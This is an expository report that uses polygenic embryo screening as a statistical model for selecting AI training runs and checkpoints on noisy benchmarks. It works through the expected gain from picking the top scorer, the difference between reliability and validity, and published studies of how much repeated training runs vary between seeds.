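# Polygenic embryo scores as a model for selecting AI training runs and checkpoints on noisy metrics

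## Two kinds of selection by score

Polygenic embryo screening ranks embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by a polygenic score, a weighted sum of many genetic variants that predicts a trait such as adult height or a disease such as type 2 diabetes. Parents who use it ask the clinic to transfer the top-ranked embryo first. The score explains only a small share of the differences between people, so choosing the top-ranked embryo improves the odds slightly, and the child may still be shorter or sicker than one from another embryo would have been.

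Developers of AI models make a similar choice. Training produces many versions of a model, and the developer scores each on a benchmark (a standard test) and keeps one that scores well. The developer wants good behaviour in use, which the benchmark only partly predicts. The arithmetic of picking a top scorer is the same for embryos and models, so embryo selection may be a guide to model selection.

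### How an embryo gets its score

Most human traits and common diseases are polygenic, meaning that hundreds or thousands of places in the genome each influence them slightly. Many non-genetic causes also contribute. The weights in a polygenic score come from a genome-wide association study, which compares DNA and trait measurements from as many as several hundred thousand people. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A laboratory reads each participant's DNA at roughly 500,000 to one million single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions where people commonly differ by one letter. Software then uses these readings to predict millions of unread positions, which is possible because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. The researchers test every SNP separately for an association with the trait and publish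 an effect size for each.

A person's score adds up these effects:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here xₖ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the counted variant at SNP k, and βₖ is its estimated effect. Two copies of a variant with weight 0.1 and one copy of a variant with weight 0.3 add 0.5 to the total. Before adding, the builder of the score usually drops SNPs that have weak evidence or duplicate a neighbour, and tunes the cut-offs on a separate dataset. Most of the remaining SNPs are only markers for nearby causal variants that nobody has identified. The precision of their weights depends on the size of the study. The score leaves out most rare variants and the environment.

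To score an embryo, an embryologist removes five to ten cells from its outer layer five to seven days after fertilisation. These cells hold very little DNA, so the laboratory copies it many times and combines the noisy reading with good-quality DNA from the parents to work out which stretches the embryo inherited from each. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, used this method to score 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles at a hospital in Changsha, China, for breast cancer risk, based on 263 SNPs. The study was retrospective, and no couple chose an embryo by the score. The highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a cycle were typically about 25 percentiles apart.

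Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, split the score of embryo i into two parts, c + xᵢ. Here c is the average of the parents' scores, and xᵢ reflects the chance draw of DNA that the embryo received from each parent. The variance of xᵢ is half the score's variance in the whole population. Since c raises or lowers the scores of all the couple's embryos equally, ranking them compares only the xᵢ.

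Embryo selection draws on a small pool. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language summary from a statistical genetics group, takes five embryos as the typical number per cycle. That figure is convenient for calculation, but many patients have fewer usable embryos. Wang and colleagues counted a mean of 3.1 transferable embryos in cycles where couples were testing for a single-gene disorder, and 1.7 in cycles that screened for abnormal chromosome numbers, a test often given to older patients. Some transferred embryos also never lead to a birth, so Klausner and colleagues argue that the relevant number is how many of the embryos could have been born.

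Companies already sell polygenic embryo scores. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, Nucleus Genomics offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of height, body mass index and intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main American professional body in the field, opposes clinical use. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), its ethics committee calls the technology unproven, says such scores account for 5 to 10 percent of clinical variation, and says selecting for non-medical traits falls outside reproductive medicine.

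### Recipes, runs and checkpoints

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and changes them step by step so that the model predicts text better. The data, architecture and training settings make up the recipe, and a training run is one execution of a recipe. Runs of the same recipe differ only by chance. The seed, a starting number for the computer's random number generator, sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, so runs with different seeds produce different models. During a run, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and developers usually average the scores from several benchmarks.

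Developers select at three points. The first is the choice between recipes, which they mostly make on small models because training a large model on each of two datasets would cost too much. They train a small model on each and use the better dataset for the large one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this procedure with 25 training datasets and models of 60 million to about one billion parameters. It measured decision accuracy, here the share of dataset pairs for which the small models gave the same ranking as the large ones. The Allen Institute for AI used this approach for its open model Olmo 3, developing the recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer and then applying it to one of 32 billion (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

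Developers can also choose between repeated runs of one recipe. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in the seed, so any differences in the results were due to chance. It measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. At the end of training, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.21 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.84 on another. The order of the seeds kept changing during training, and the seeds nearest to neutral on one benchmark were not the nearest on the other. The paper concludes that choosing a seed is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce bias, though it tested only ten small models and one kind of behaviour.

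Choosing between checkpoints of one run is the most routine of the three, since producing the candidates takes almost no extra computation. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 runs of fine-tuning, a stage of further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Each run left between 10 and 31 checkpoints, and the accuracy of the best and the worst differed by a median of 3.5 points. In the 60 mathematical runs where Chang and colleagues could test selection, picking the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Checkpoints can therefore differ in accuracy without validation results showing which is better. Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints during pretraining, the main,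 earlier stage of training, and *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) proposes averaging the parameters of adjacent checkpoints to reduce this.

In practice the three choices overlap. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter model with four learning rates (settings for the size of each training step), which count here as four recipes. It then spent about twelve hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

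The meaning of "noise" depends on what a developer is choosing between. Heineman and colleagues count differences between seeds and between late checkpoints as noise, which is right for their purpose, because a developer who wants the better dataset does not care which seed was lucky. But a developer choosing between seeds has only those differences to select on.

### Proxy, target and the two ways to miss

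People selecting embryos and people selecting AI training runs or checkpoints both rank a pool of candidates by a proxy, the score they can see, to find one that does well on a target, the quantity they care about. The correlation r between proxy and target runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they rise and fall together. In a simple linear model, its square, R², is the variance explained, which is the share of the target's variance that the proxy predicts. The selection gain is the expected target value of the top-scoring candidate minus the pool's average target value.

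A proxy can be weak because its reliability is low or because its validity is low. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between candidates rather than measurement noise. Validity is how closely the proxy would track the target without that noise.

Take an invented case. A developer trains many runs of one recipe, and their benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, hence a variance of 25. Repeated testing on fresh questions shows that 16 of those 25 units come from lasting differences between the runs and 9 from the luck of the questions. The reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. Suppose the noise-free score would have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the model's work for users, which is the validity. Noise that has nothing to do with the target shrinks the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

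r = 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4, so R² = 0.16

The benchmark predicts 16 percent of the variance in the target. A much longer test could push the reliability towards 1, but it would still predict at most 25 percent, because more questions of the same kind don't improve validity.

Polygenic scores are limited almost entirely by their validity. Capalbo and colleagues report that companies have shown very close agreement between scores computed from a few embryo cells and scores from larger samples. A second biopsy would therefore change little. An error in a weight recurs unchanged every time the laboratory computes the score, and only a better association study can reduce it.

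Benchmarks are often unreliable as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models by reinforcement learning, gives the example of a 36-question test. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly 16 points on either side of its score, which is wider than most gaps between checkpoints that a developer would want to detect. When the team retested its apparent best checkpoints on 500 questions, their scores fell by 7 to 11 points. One should expect part of such a fall because of the winner's curse. A candidate that comes first on a noisy test has usually had some luck, so its measured score tends to overstate its true quality.

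A score can also lack validity, meaning that it doesn't closely track the target. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers compared five late checkpoints, which were within 3 points of each other on one of the main accuracy measures. The final checkpoint scored best for textual similarity to the reference answers, but they released an earlier one, partly because it was the only one that passed all four tests on real workloads. With so few tests, the released checkpoint may also have passed by luck, but the tests were closer to the target than the larger benchmark was.

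A proxy can also lose accuracy when it is used outside the population or setting where it was built. Portability is how much of its accuracy it keeps there. This matters for a score estimated in British adults and applied to a family in Nigeria, and equally for a school mathematics benchmark that a developer uses to choose a model for office work.

### How far the two cases line up

| | Embryo selection | Model selection |
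|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Embryo | Candidate model (a run or a checkpoint) |
| Common origin | The two parents | The recipe |
| Source of chance differences | The draw of DNA from each parent | The seed |
| Proxy | Polygenic score | Benchmark average |
| Target | Adult trait | Behaviour in use |

The table best fits the choice between repeated runs of one recipe. Results from different seeds vary around the recipe's average, much as the xᵢ of sibling embryos vary around their parents' average. Choosing between recipes is more like choosing between donors, because the common part c also varies, so the candidates can differ more. Checkpoints of one run have no close counterpart in embryo selection, because they are successive states of a single model and neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training history.

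A polygenic score predicts a trait that does not yet exist. The adult whose height or heart disease is at stake cannot be examined for decades, and for that reason Capalbo and colleagues consider a controlled trial of embryo screening impossible. A benchmark, by contrast, measures a model that already exists, so a developer who doubts the result can test the same model again the next day or try it for a week on the work it is meant for. This advantage is smaller when choosing between training recipes, because a small model stands in for a large one that nobody has trained yet, and the developer's position is then closer to the parents'.

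Polygenic scores are weak proxies, so selecting embryos by score allows only a small gain. Carmi Lab estimates that choosing the best of five would add about 2.5 cm of height on average, and the scores predict less well between siblings than between unrelated people. Does a weak proxy limit the selection of models in the same way, or can developers escape the limit by measuring more, drawing more candidates or testing closer to the target? The results on embryos come from statistical genetics and those on models from machine learning. This report marks calculations that apply a formula from one field to the other, because they come from neither literature.

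## The average gain from picking the top scorer

Three quantities determine the average gain from picking the top scorer: the number of candidates, the correlation between proxy and target, and the candidates' spread on the target. The gain is proportional to the correlation and to the spread, but it grows much more slowly with the number of candidates.

### The formula

Suppose a pool holds n candidates from the same source, such as embryos from one couple or repeated runs of one recipe. Their target values have standard deviation σ, and within such pools proxy and target have correlation ρ. Rescaling the proxy scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 leaves the ranking unchanged. If the proxy predicts the target along a straight line, a candidate with rescaled score z has an expected target value of

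average + ρ × σ × z

When ρ = 0.5, candidates that score two standard deviations above the mean on the proxy average only one standard deviation above the mean on the target.

The chooser takes the highest z in the pool. Let e(n) be the average of that highest score over many pools of n candidates. Putting e(n) in place of z and subtracting the average gives the selection gain:

gain = e(n) × ρ × σ

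If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), e(n) depends only on n. With two candidates the calculation is short. The higher of two scores equals their mean plus half the distance between them. Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have a mean of 0 on average and lie 2/√π, or 1.128, apart on average, so e(2) is 0.564. For larger pools, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, evaluate an integral:

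e(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral weights each value x by the density for one draw landing at x while the other n − 1 fall below it. The factor n appears because any draw may be the highest. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for every n up to 200.

| Candidates (n) | e(n) | Chance that one more candidate would score highest |
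|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 1 in 1,001 |

Going from two candidates to ten nearly triples the gain, but going from ten to 100 raises it by only 63 percent. Branwen (2016) explains this slowdown for embryos in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Each new candidate is less likely than the one before to beat all the others, as the last column shows. When one does, it tends to beat the old record by less, because the normal distribution thins out so fast in its tail. A common shortcut, √(2 ln n), has roughly the right shape but is much too high for small pools. It gives 1.79 for five candidates instead of 1.16, and DasGupta and colleagues advise against it unless n is enormous.

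The gain is proportional to the correlation ρ, which is the square root of the variance explained, R². A proxy with an R² of 4 percent has a correlation of 0.2, so it yields a fifth of the gain that a perfect proxy would from the same pool. A score can therefore be somewhat useful for selection even when it barely predicts how one candidate will turn out. Doubling R² multiplies the gain by 1.41, which is about the same improvement as enlarging the pool from ten candidates to 42.

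### Why siblings offer less to choose from

Geneticists usually measure a score's accuracy and a trait's spread across a whole population, but embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated people do. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) worked out how this changes the gain in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They put scores in the units of the trait, so a height score of +3 predicts a height 3 cm above average. If r is the correlation between score and trait in the population, and σ is now the trait's standard deviation in that population, the scores have a variance of r²σ².

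Their model splits each score as Klausner and colleagues do, so only half of this variance lies between one couple's embryos. The embryos' scores therefore have a standard deviation of rσ/√2, and the gain is e(n) times that:

gain = e(n) × r × σ / √2

This is the general formula with population figures put in. The product of ρ and σ, both measured within the pool, is the standard deviation of the predicted values in that pool. For siblings, it equals rσ/√2, where r and σ are measured in the population. To check this with height, suppose genetic differences account for 80 percent of the variance, and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings. Siblings of one sex then have a standard deviation of about 4.6 cm, against 6 cm in the population. A score with r = 0.49 in the population has a correlation of about 0.45 with height within a family. Multiplying 0.45 by 4.6 cm gives a standard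 deviation of about 2.1 cm for the predictions, as does multiplying 0.49 by 6 cm and dividing by √2. The division by √2 applies only to population figures, so a developer who measures the spread and the correlation among the training runs themselves should not include it.

Halving the variance assumes that parents pair up without regard to the trait. Couples tend to resemble each other, which makes their embryos more alike, so Karavani and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. The effect was too small to show in their data, where embryos simulated from 102 real couples gave the same gains as embryos simulated from random pairs. Animal breeders mostly avoid the loss from relatedness by choosing among young males from the wider population, which raises the gain by a factor of √2 for an equally accurate score. They also have far more candidates to choose from.

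### Height and cognitive ability

Since nobody can yet follow scored embryos to adulthood, Karavani and colleagues simulated them. They took the genomes of the 102 couples, who were Ashkenazi Jews in a study of longevity, and of 919 young Greek men whom they paired at random on a computer. For each pair they recombined the parents' chromosomes as inheritance does and produced ten or fifty virtual embryos. The weights for the scores came from association studies of about 700,000 people for height and 235,000 for intelligence. Among the real adults in the two groups, the scores explained 24.3 percent of the variance in height and 4.3 percent of the variance in IQ, so r was 0.493 and 0.207. With five embryos the formula gives:

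height: 1.163 × 0.493 × 6 cm / √2 ≈ 2.4 cm

IQ: 1.163 × 0.207 × 15 points / √2 ≈ 2.6 points

The published average gains are about 2.5 cm in height and 2.5 IQ points, or about 3 of each with ten embryos. Carmi Lab points out that the two numbers are similar only because of the units used. The gain in height is about 40 percent of a standard deviation and the gain in IQ about 15 percent, because the height score is much more accurate.

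To check how the gain depends on R², Karavani and colleagues made deliberately weak scores. The first used only the variants on chromosome 1, the next added chromosome 2, and so on up to chromosome 22. The average gain in the simulated families rose with the square root of R², as the formula predicts. By the same formula, with ten embryos, doubling the R² for height from 25 to 50 percent would raise the gain from about 3 cm to 4.2 cm, and a score that captured everything heritable about height would raise it to about 5.5 cm.

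Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain than the one before. Karavani and colleagues put the gain from 1,000 embryos at 1.7 times the gain from ten. That figure uses the approximation that e(n) is proportional to √(ln n), and the exact values in the table give 2.1. A separate simulation by a statistical geneticist, in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, agrees with the exact values. Selecting for educational attainment added about ten months of schooling with ten embryos and about twenty with 1,000.

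In practice, most of the progress has come from better scores, although Branwen argues that the number of embryos is the main constraint and that even a perfect predictor achieves little with three of them. The two views are compatible because the factors multiply. Raising the R² for height from 24.3 to 80 percent makes the gain 1.8 times as large whatever the number of embryos. The gain rises from 1.8 to 3.2 cm with three embryos and would rise from 6.0 to 10.9 cm with 300. Better scores have contributed more because nobody can currently offer a couple 300 embryos, whereas a larger association study improves the score for every couple.

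### The 28-family test

The 2.5 cm is an average over very different outcomes, and some of the variation is already present in the scores. When Karavani and colleagues simulated ten embryos per couple, the predicted gain in height ranged from about 1 to 6 cm between couples. This range is due partly to chance differences among the embryos and partly to the parents' DNA. Where each parent carries two identical copies of a variant, all their embryos are alike at that position, so it offers nothing to select. The expected gain doesn't depend on whether the parents' total scores are high or low.

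Much more of the variation comes from what the score leaves out. To see its effect in real people, Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large Jewish families whose children had finished growing. The families had 3 to 20 children each, with an average of 9.6. The researchers measured everyone's height, adjusted it for age and sex, and computed the polygenic scores. They then treated each set of siblings as embryos from a single IVF cycle and asked what would have happened if the parents had chosen the top scorer.

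On average, the top scorer was taller than the family average by about as much as the formula predicts. The difference reached 10 cm in some families, but in 5 of the 28 the top scorer was shorter than the family average. The top scorer was the tallest child in only 7 families. The tallest child was on average 3.0 cm taller than the top scorer, close to the 3.1 cm the model predicts.

These results are clearly better than chance. A child picked at random would fall below the family average in about 14 of the 28 families, but the top scorer did so in only 5. In repeated random draws of seven children from each family, the top scorer was the tallest in 31.5 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for a random pick and 33.4 percent predicted by the model. With only 28 families, the individual rates are imprecise (the 95 percent confidence interval around 7 in 28 runs from about 11 to 45 percent),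 and one sample of Jewish families cannot show how well the score would work elsewhere. Still, the test supported the predictions using real adult heights, which no simulation can provide.

For a single child, the useful figure is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the adult value 95 percent of the time. If the chosen embryo's score predicts a value P, the interval is

P ± 1.96 × σ × √(1 − R²)

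For height, with R² at 24.3 percent, the interval extends about 10 cm on either side of the prediction, compared with 11.8 cm without any score. For IQ, it extends 28.8 points on either side with the score and 29.4 without it, so the score barely narrows the range. Knowing the parents' heights or test results narrows both intervals somewhat further. Karavani and colleagues also considered an ideal case, in which the score and the parents' measurements together capture everything heritable. The interval for height would still be ±5 cm, and for IQ it would be between ±13 and ±19 points, depending on how heritable IQ is.

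In one of their examples, a hypothetical future score explains 15 percent of the variance in IQ, the score and the parents' IQs together capture all of IQ's heritability, and an average couple chooses the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ would be about 106, with about a one in four chance of being below 100.

### A newer score for cognitive ability

In 2019 Carmi Lab expected the gain for IQ to rise substantially as association studies grew, and it has. In 2026 Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, reported a new score for cognitive ability. It explained 16.4 percent of the variance in a 13-question reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British research database, nearly four times the 2019 figure. The forecasting formula that Karavani and colleagues used gives about 18 percent for an association study of ten million people. Herasight came close to that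 with far fewer people by combining results for many related tests and traits.

An R² from the population overstates what a score can do among siblings, for reasons that researchers still dispute. Herasight therefore also compared 4,642 pairs of siblings. Between unrelated people, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.406 standard deviations in the test result. Between siblings the same difference in score went with 0.355, which is about 0.88 times as much. The sibling figure is the right one to put in place of r:

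1.163 × 0.355 × 15 points / √2 ≈ 4.4 points

So choosing the best of five embryos would now add about 4.4 IQ points on average. This figure is newly calculated from the company's inputs, and the company did not report it. The population figure would have given 5.0 points. Sampling error in the sibling comparison alone gives a plausible range of 3.9 to 4.9 points.

Herasight argues for a larger gain because a 13-question test measures ability noisily, with a reliability of about 0.61, and this noise makes the polygenic score look less accurate than it is. Correcting for it raises the sibling figure from 0.355 to 0.456 and the gain to about 5.6 points. The correction is reasonable if parents care about underlying ability rather than the result of one short test, but the estimated gain then also depends on the estimate of reliability.

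Everyone who wrote the report works for Herasight and owns shares in it. They withheld the details of how they built the score, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 16.4 percent. The result is more credible because they kept the British siblings out of the data used to build the score, and because a second sample of 736 American sibling pairs, aged nine and ten, gave a similar figure of 0.363, though with a much larger margin of error.

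Scores may have limited room to improve. By one estimate from sibling studies, a perfect score based on common variants would explain 14 percent of the variance in IQ within families. The Infinitesimal used that estimate to calculate a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos, and Herasight's score would already give 5.8. Measuring cognitive ability better or including rare variants, which most scores leave out, could raise the maximum gain.

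### The same formula for training runs

The formula contains nothing specific to genetics. Take an invented example, in which a developer trains eight models from one recipe, changing only the seed. Their true performance on the work they are meant for has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the correlation between measured benchmark score and true performance is 0.5. The developer keeps the top scorer:

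1.424 × 0.5 × 0.5 points ≈ 0.36 points

This calculation and the others in the rest of this section apply the geneticists' formula to machine learning and come from neither literature.

Training eight more models would double the cost and raise the expected gain from 0.36 to 0.44 points. Keeping eight models but using a benchmark with a correlation of 0.7 would raise it to 0.50. The benchmark is the better choice if finding it costs less than eight training runs, which it often will. If the spread between runs were only 0.1 points, even a perfect benchmark would add just 0.14 points, so a developer should know how much repeated runs really differ before paying for more of them.

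The 0.36-point gain is again an average. Among runs with the same benchmark score, true performance still varies with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, which is more than the expected gain. In about one case in five, the chosen run would be worse than the average of its pool. The middle 95 percent of outcomes would range from about half a point below that average to 1.2 points above it.

An average gain is a more useful guide when it covers many independent choices. If 10,000 couples each chose the best of five embryos for height, their good and bad luck would nearly cancel out. Their average gain would fall within about a millimetre of the expected 2.4 cm, provided the inputs to the formula were right. A public health service could plan around that number. But each couple has only one or two children, so its own gain will differ from the average.

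A developer who ships one model is in the same position as the couple. Even if the model has a hundred million users, their luck doesn't average out as it does across many families, because they all receive the same model. If the top scorer is one of the one in five that are worse than average, it is worse for every user.

When the runs already exist and the developer knows nothing else about them, the top scorer is still the best bet. The average gain is also a sensible guide for a developer who makes many such choices, for instance at every stage of training or for every new release, because luck evens out over a long series. But it is a poor basis for assuming that any one release has improved.

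### What the formula assumes

The formula requires the proxy scores to be normally distributed. The target values can have any distribution, as long as their average changes linearly with the proxy score. Polygenic scores are close to normal because each is the sum of many small contributions, but benchmark scores may not be. For example, if nine out of ten runs of a recipe are equally good and the tenth fails and scores 10 points lower, the standard deviation is 3 points. With ten runs and a perfect benchmark, the formula gives a gain of 4.6 points. The true gain is 1 point, because the average run scores only 1 point below a run that doesn't fail.

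The straight-line relationship matters most at the top of the scale, where the selected candidates are. An extra point there has to predict as much improvement as an extra point in the middle. A benchmark near its maximum score may not meet this requirement, since the last few points can depend on ambiguous questions or quirks of the marking. Karavani and colleagues note that polygenic scores built from common variants predict poorly at the other end of the scale, for extremely short people, some of whom carry a rare variant with a large effect. The formula also covers only one continuous target at a time. Selecting against a disease that a person either has or does not have requires a different calculation, as does selecting on several traits at once.

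The calculation also assumes that the candidates are fixed before anyone looks at the scores. Selecting among fixed candidates leaves the relation between proxy and target unchanged, whereas training a model to raise its benchmark score can alter it.

The formula also assumes that the n candidates are independent apart from their common origin, which checkpoints from one run are not. The reasoning for siblings extends to checkpoints if the scores of every pair have the same correlation c. Differences between candidates then account for a share 1 − c of the variance, so the gain for unrelated candidates is multiplied by √(1 − c). For siblings c is one half, which gives the 1/√2. If the scores of late checkpoints had a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be only 32 percent of that from the same number of unrelated candidates. This is only a rough guide, because real checkpoints resemble their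 neighbours more than distant ones.

The formula gives the gain over the pool's average, which is the right baseline if the chooser would otherwise have picked at random. A developer with no reason to prefer one seed effectively does pick at random. With checkpoints, the developer would normally have kept the last one, so selection adds less than the formula suggests if the last checkpoint tends to be better than average. Chang and colleagues used the last checkpoint as their baseline and found almost no gain.

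Finally, the chooser must be able to use the top candidate. IVF patients often can't, because the best-scoring embryo may not survive freezing or may not implant, and they then have to try the next best. Branwen modelled these losses for two real groups of IVF patients, from the number of eggs through to miscarriages. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos would have added about 3 IQ points if the top one always led to a birth. For the two groups of patients, the expected gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points. Developers don't face this loss as long as they keep the files from each finished training run.

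## How much repeated training runs really differ

Selecting among repeated runs is worthwhile only if σ, their true spread on the target, is large enough. The runs' scores will differ even if σ is zero, because equally good models get different questions right by luck. A developer who sees two runs score a point apart therefore needs to know how much of that gap would remain on new questions.

The variance in measured scores is the sum of the variance in true scores and the variance from luck. Reliability is the share of that sum that comes from true scores. A run's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind. Repeating the training cannot show whether the true score tracks the target, which is a question of validity.

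### 60,000 runs of one recipe

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separated the two parts by repeatedly training a nine-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 10,000 test images. Training lasted 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training data). Jordan ran each version 60,000 times, which is feasible only with small models, and changed only the seed.

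The 64-epoch networks classified 94.42 percent of the test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, and some runs scored above 95 percent, making at least a tenth fewer errors than average. For most of the benchmark's history, less than one point separated the two best published methods, so a lucky seed could look as valuable as a new method.

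To find out whether these seeds were better or only lucky, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. A better run would tend to do well on both. After short training, scores on the two halves were correlated, but after 64 epochs the correlation had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Of all 60,000 runs, the one that scored highest on the first half was not above average on the second.

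### Why the luck does not carry over

Jordan's explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Each test image has its own error rate, the share of runs that misclassify it, but knowing whether a run misclassified one image barely helps predict its other errors. For example, 36.2 percent of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7 percent did so for another. If the two results were independent, 21.97 percent of runs (0.362 × 0.607) would classify both correctly. The actual figure was 21.83 percent.

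A run's score then behaves like the result of tossing one biased coin per image. With n images and an error rate of εᵢ for image i, luck produces a variance of

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

An image that every run gets right adds nothing to this sum, and one that half the runs get wrong adds the most. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. Subtracting the variance from luck leaves the true spread:

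√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points

Jordan's more exact calculation gives a true standard deviation of 0.033 points. The true variance was about 20 times smaller than the measured variance, so the reliability was about 0.05. Choosing the best of ten runs would gain only 0.05 points, even with a perfect test. After four epochs, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one was 0.52, so some of the partly trained networks really were better than others. Further training nearly eliminated these differences.

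Networks with the same true accuracy can still disagree about individual images, and Jordan proves that this disagreement makes their test scores vary. The proof relies on calibration, which means, for example, that among the images that 30 to 40 percent of runs label as cats, about 30 to 40 percent really are cats. In a task with two classes, calibration implies that the variance in scores due to luck is about the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test items. With an error rate of 10 percent and 1,000 test items, the scores of equally good runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The rule closely predicted the measured variance in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan built from CIFAR-10, so a developer can estimate the variance for such tasks without repeating the training. With more than two classes, the theory gives only a lower limit on the variance.

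### When the best seed is worth finding

Jordan also found a case where runs of the same recipe differed in quality. Jordan fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, repeating the training 1,000 times for each version.

| | CIFAR-10 network, 64 epochs | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured standard deviation (points) | 0.149 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
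| True standard deviation (points) | 0.033 | 0.21 | 2.08 |
| Reliability | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Gain from choosing the best of ten (points) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 3.0 |

The standard deviations are Jordan's. The last two rows are new calculations. The gains come from the geneticists' formula, assuming the developer ranks ten runs on a test as long as Jordan's.

For BERT base, luck accounts for 93 percent of the variance in scores. Choosing the best of ten seeds would raise true accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so a developer might as well train once. Similarly, in Jordan's data, the top 15 percent of seeds on a validation set beat the average on the test set by 0.09 points, a difference that chance could produce in a group of 150 runs. For BERT large, choosing the best of ten seeds would gain about three points, which could well justify fine-tuning ten times.

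The three-point figure is rough because the formula assumes normally distributed scores. The large model's accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs, which suggests that some runs failed outright. If so, much of the gain from selection would come from avoiding failed runs, and little from finding exceptional ones. Jordan cites earlier advice for making this fine-tuning more stable, such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate. If this advice works, developers have less need to select among runs.

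The image networks showed a milder form of the same problem. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the measured standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but raised the true variance about fivefold and lowered the average accuracy. Large true differences between runs can therefore result from a poorly tuned recipe. They can also appear when the test data differ from the training data, which is the other exception Jordan found.

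Whether a seed that scores well on one test set also scores well on another can depend on the dataset too. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) repeated Jordan's test for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 0.966 for models that read handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for models trained on a dataset called Mars Frost.

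### Repeated runs of language models

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so most studies compare three to ten runs and report only the measured spread. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. At the end of training, the standard deviation between runs was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 1.75 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.

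The larger figure doesn't show that the runs differed in programming ability, because at their average HumanEval score of 12 percent, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points among equally good models. On HellaSwag, the true spread is probably below 0.12 points, because luck tends to inflate the measured variance. If so, choosing the best of ten runs with a perfect test would gain less than 0.2 points.

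Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the spread between seeds on one fixed test is only part of the error in a benchmark score. Every run answers the same questions, so the spread does not measure how the scores would change with other questions. Jordan needed two halves of a test set for the same reason.

Other measured spreads range from a few tenths of a point to a few points. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a three-billion-parameter model had benchmark averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 percent. *MLToolBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model for machine-learning work and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points across three seeds. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that chance can move accuracy by 2 to 4 points in 1.3-billion-parameter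 models trained on comparatively little text. All these figures include luck, so the true spreads are probably smaller.

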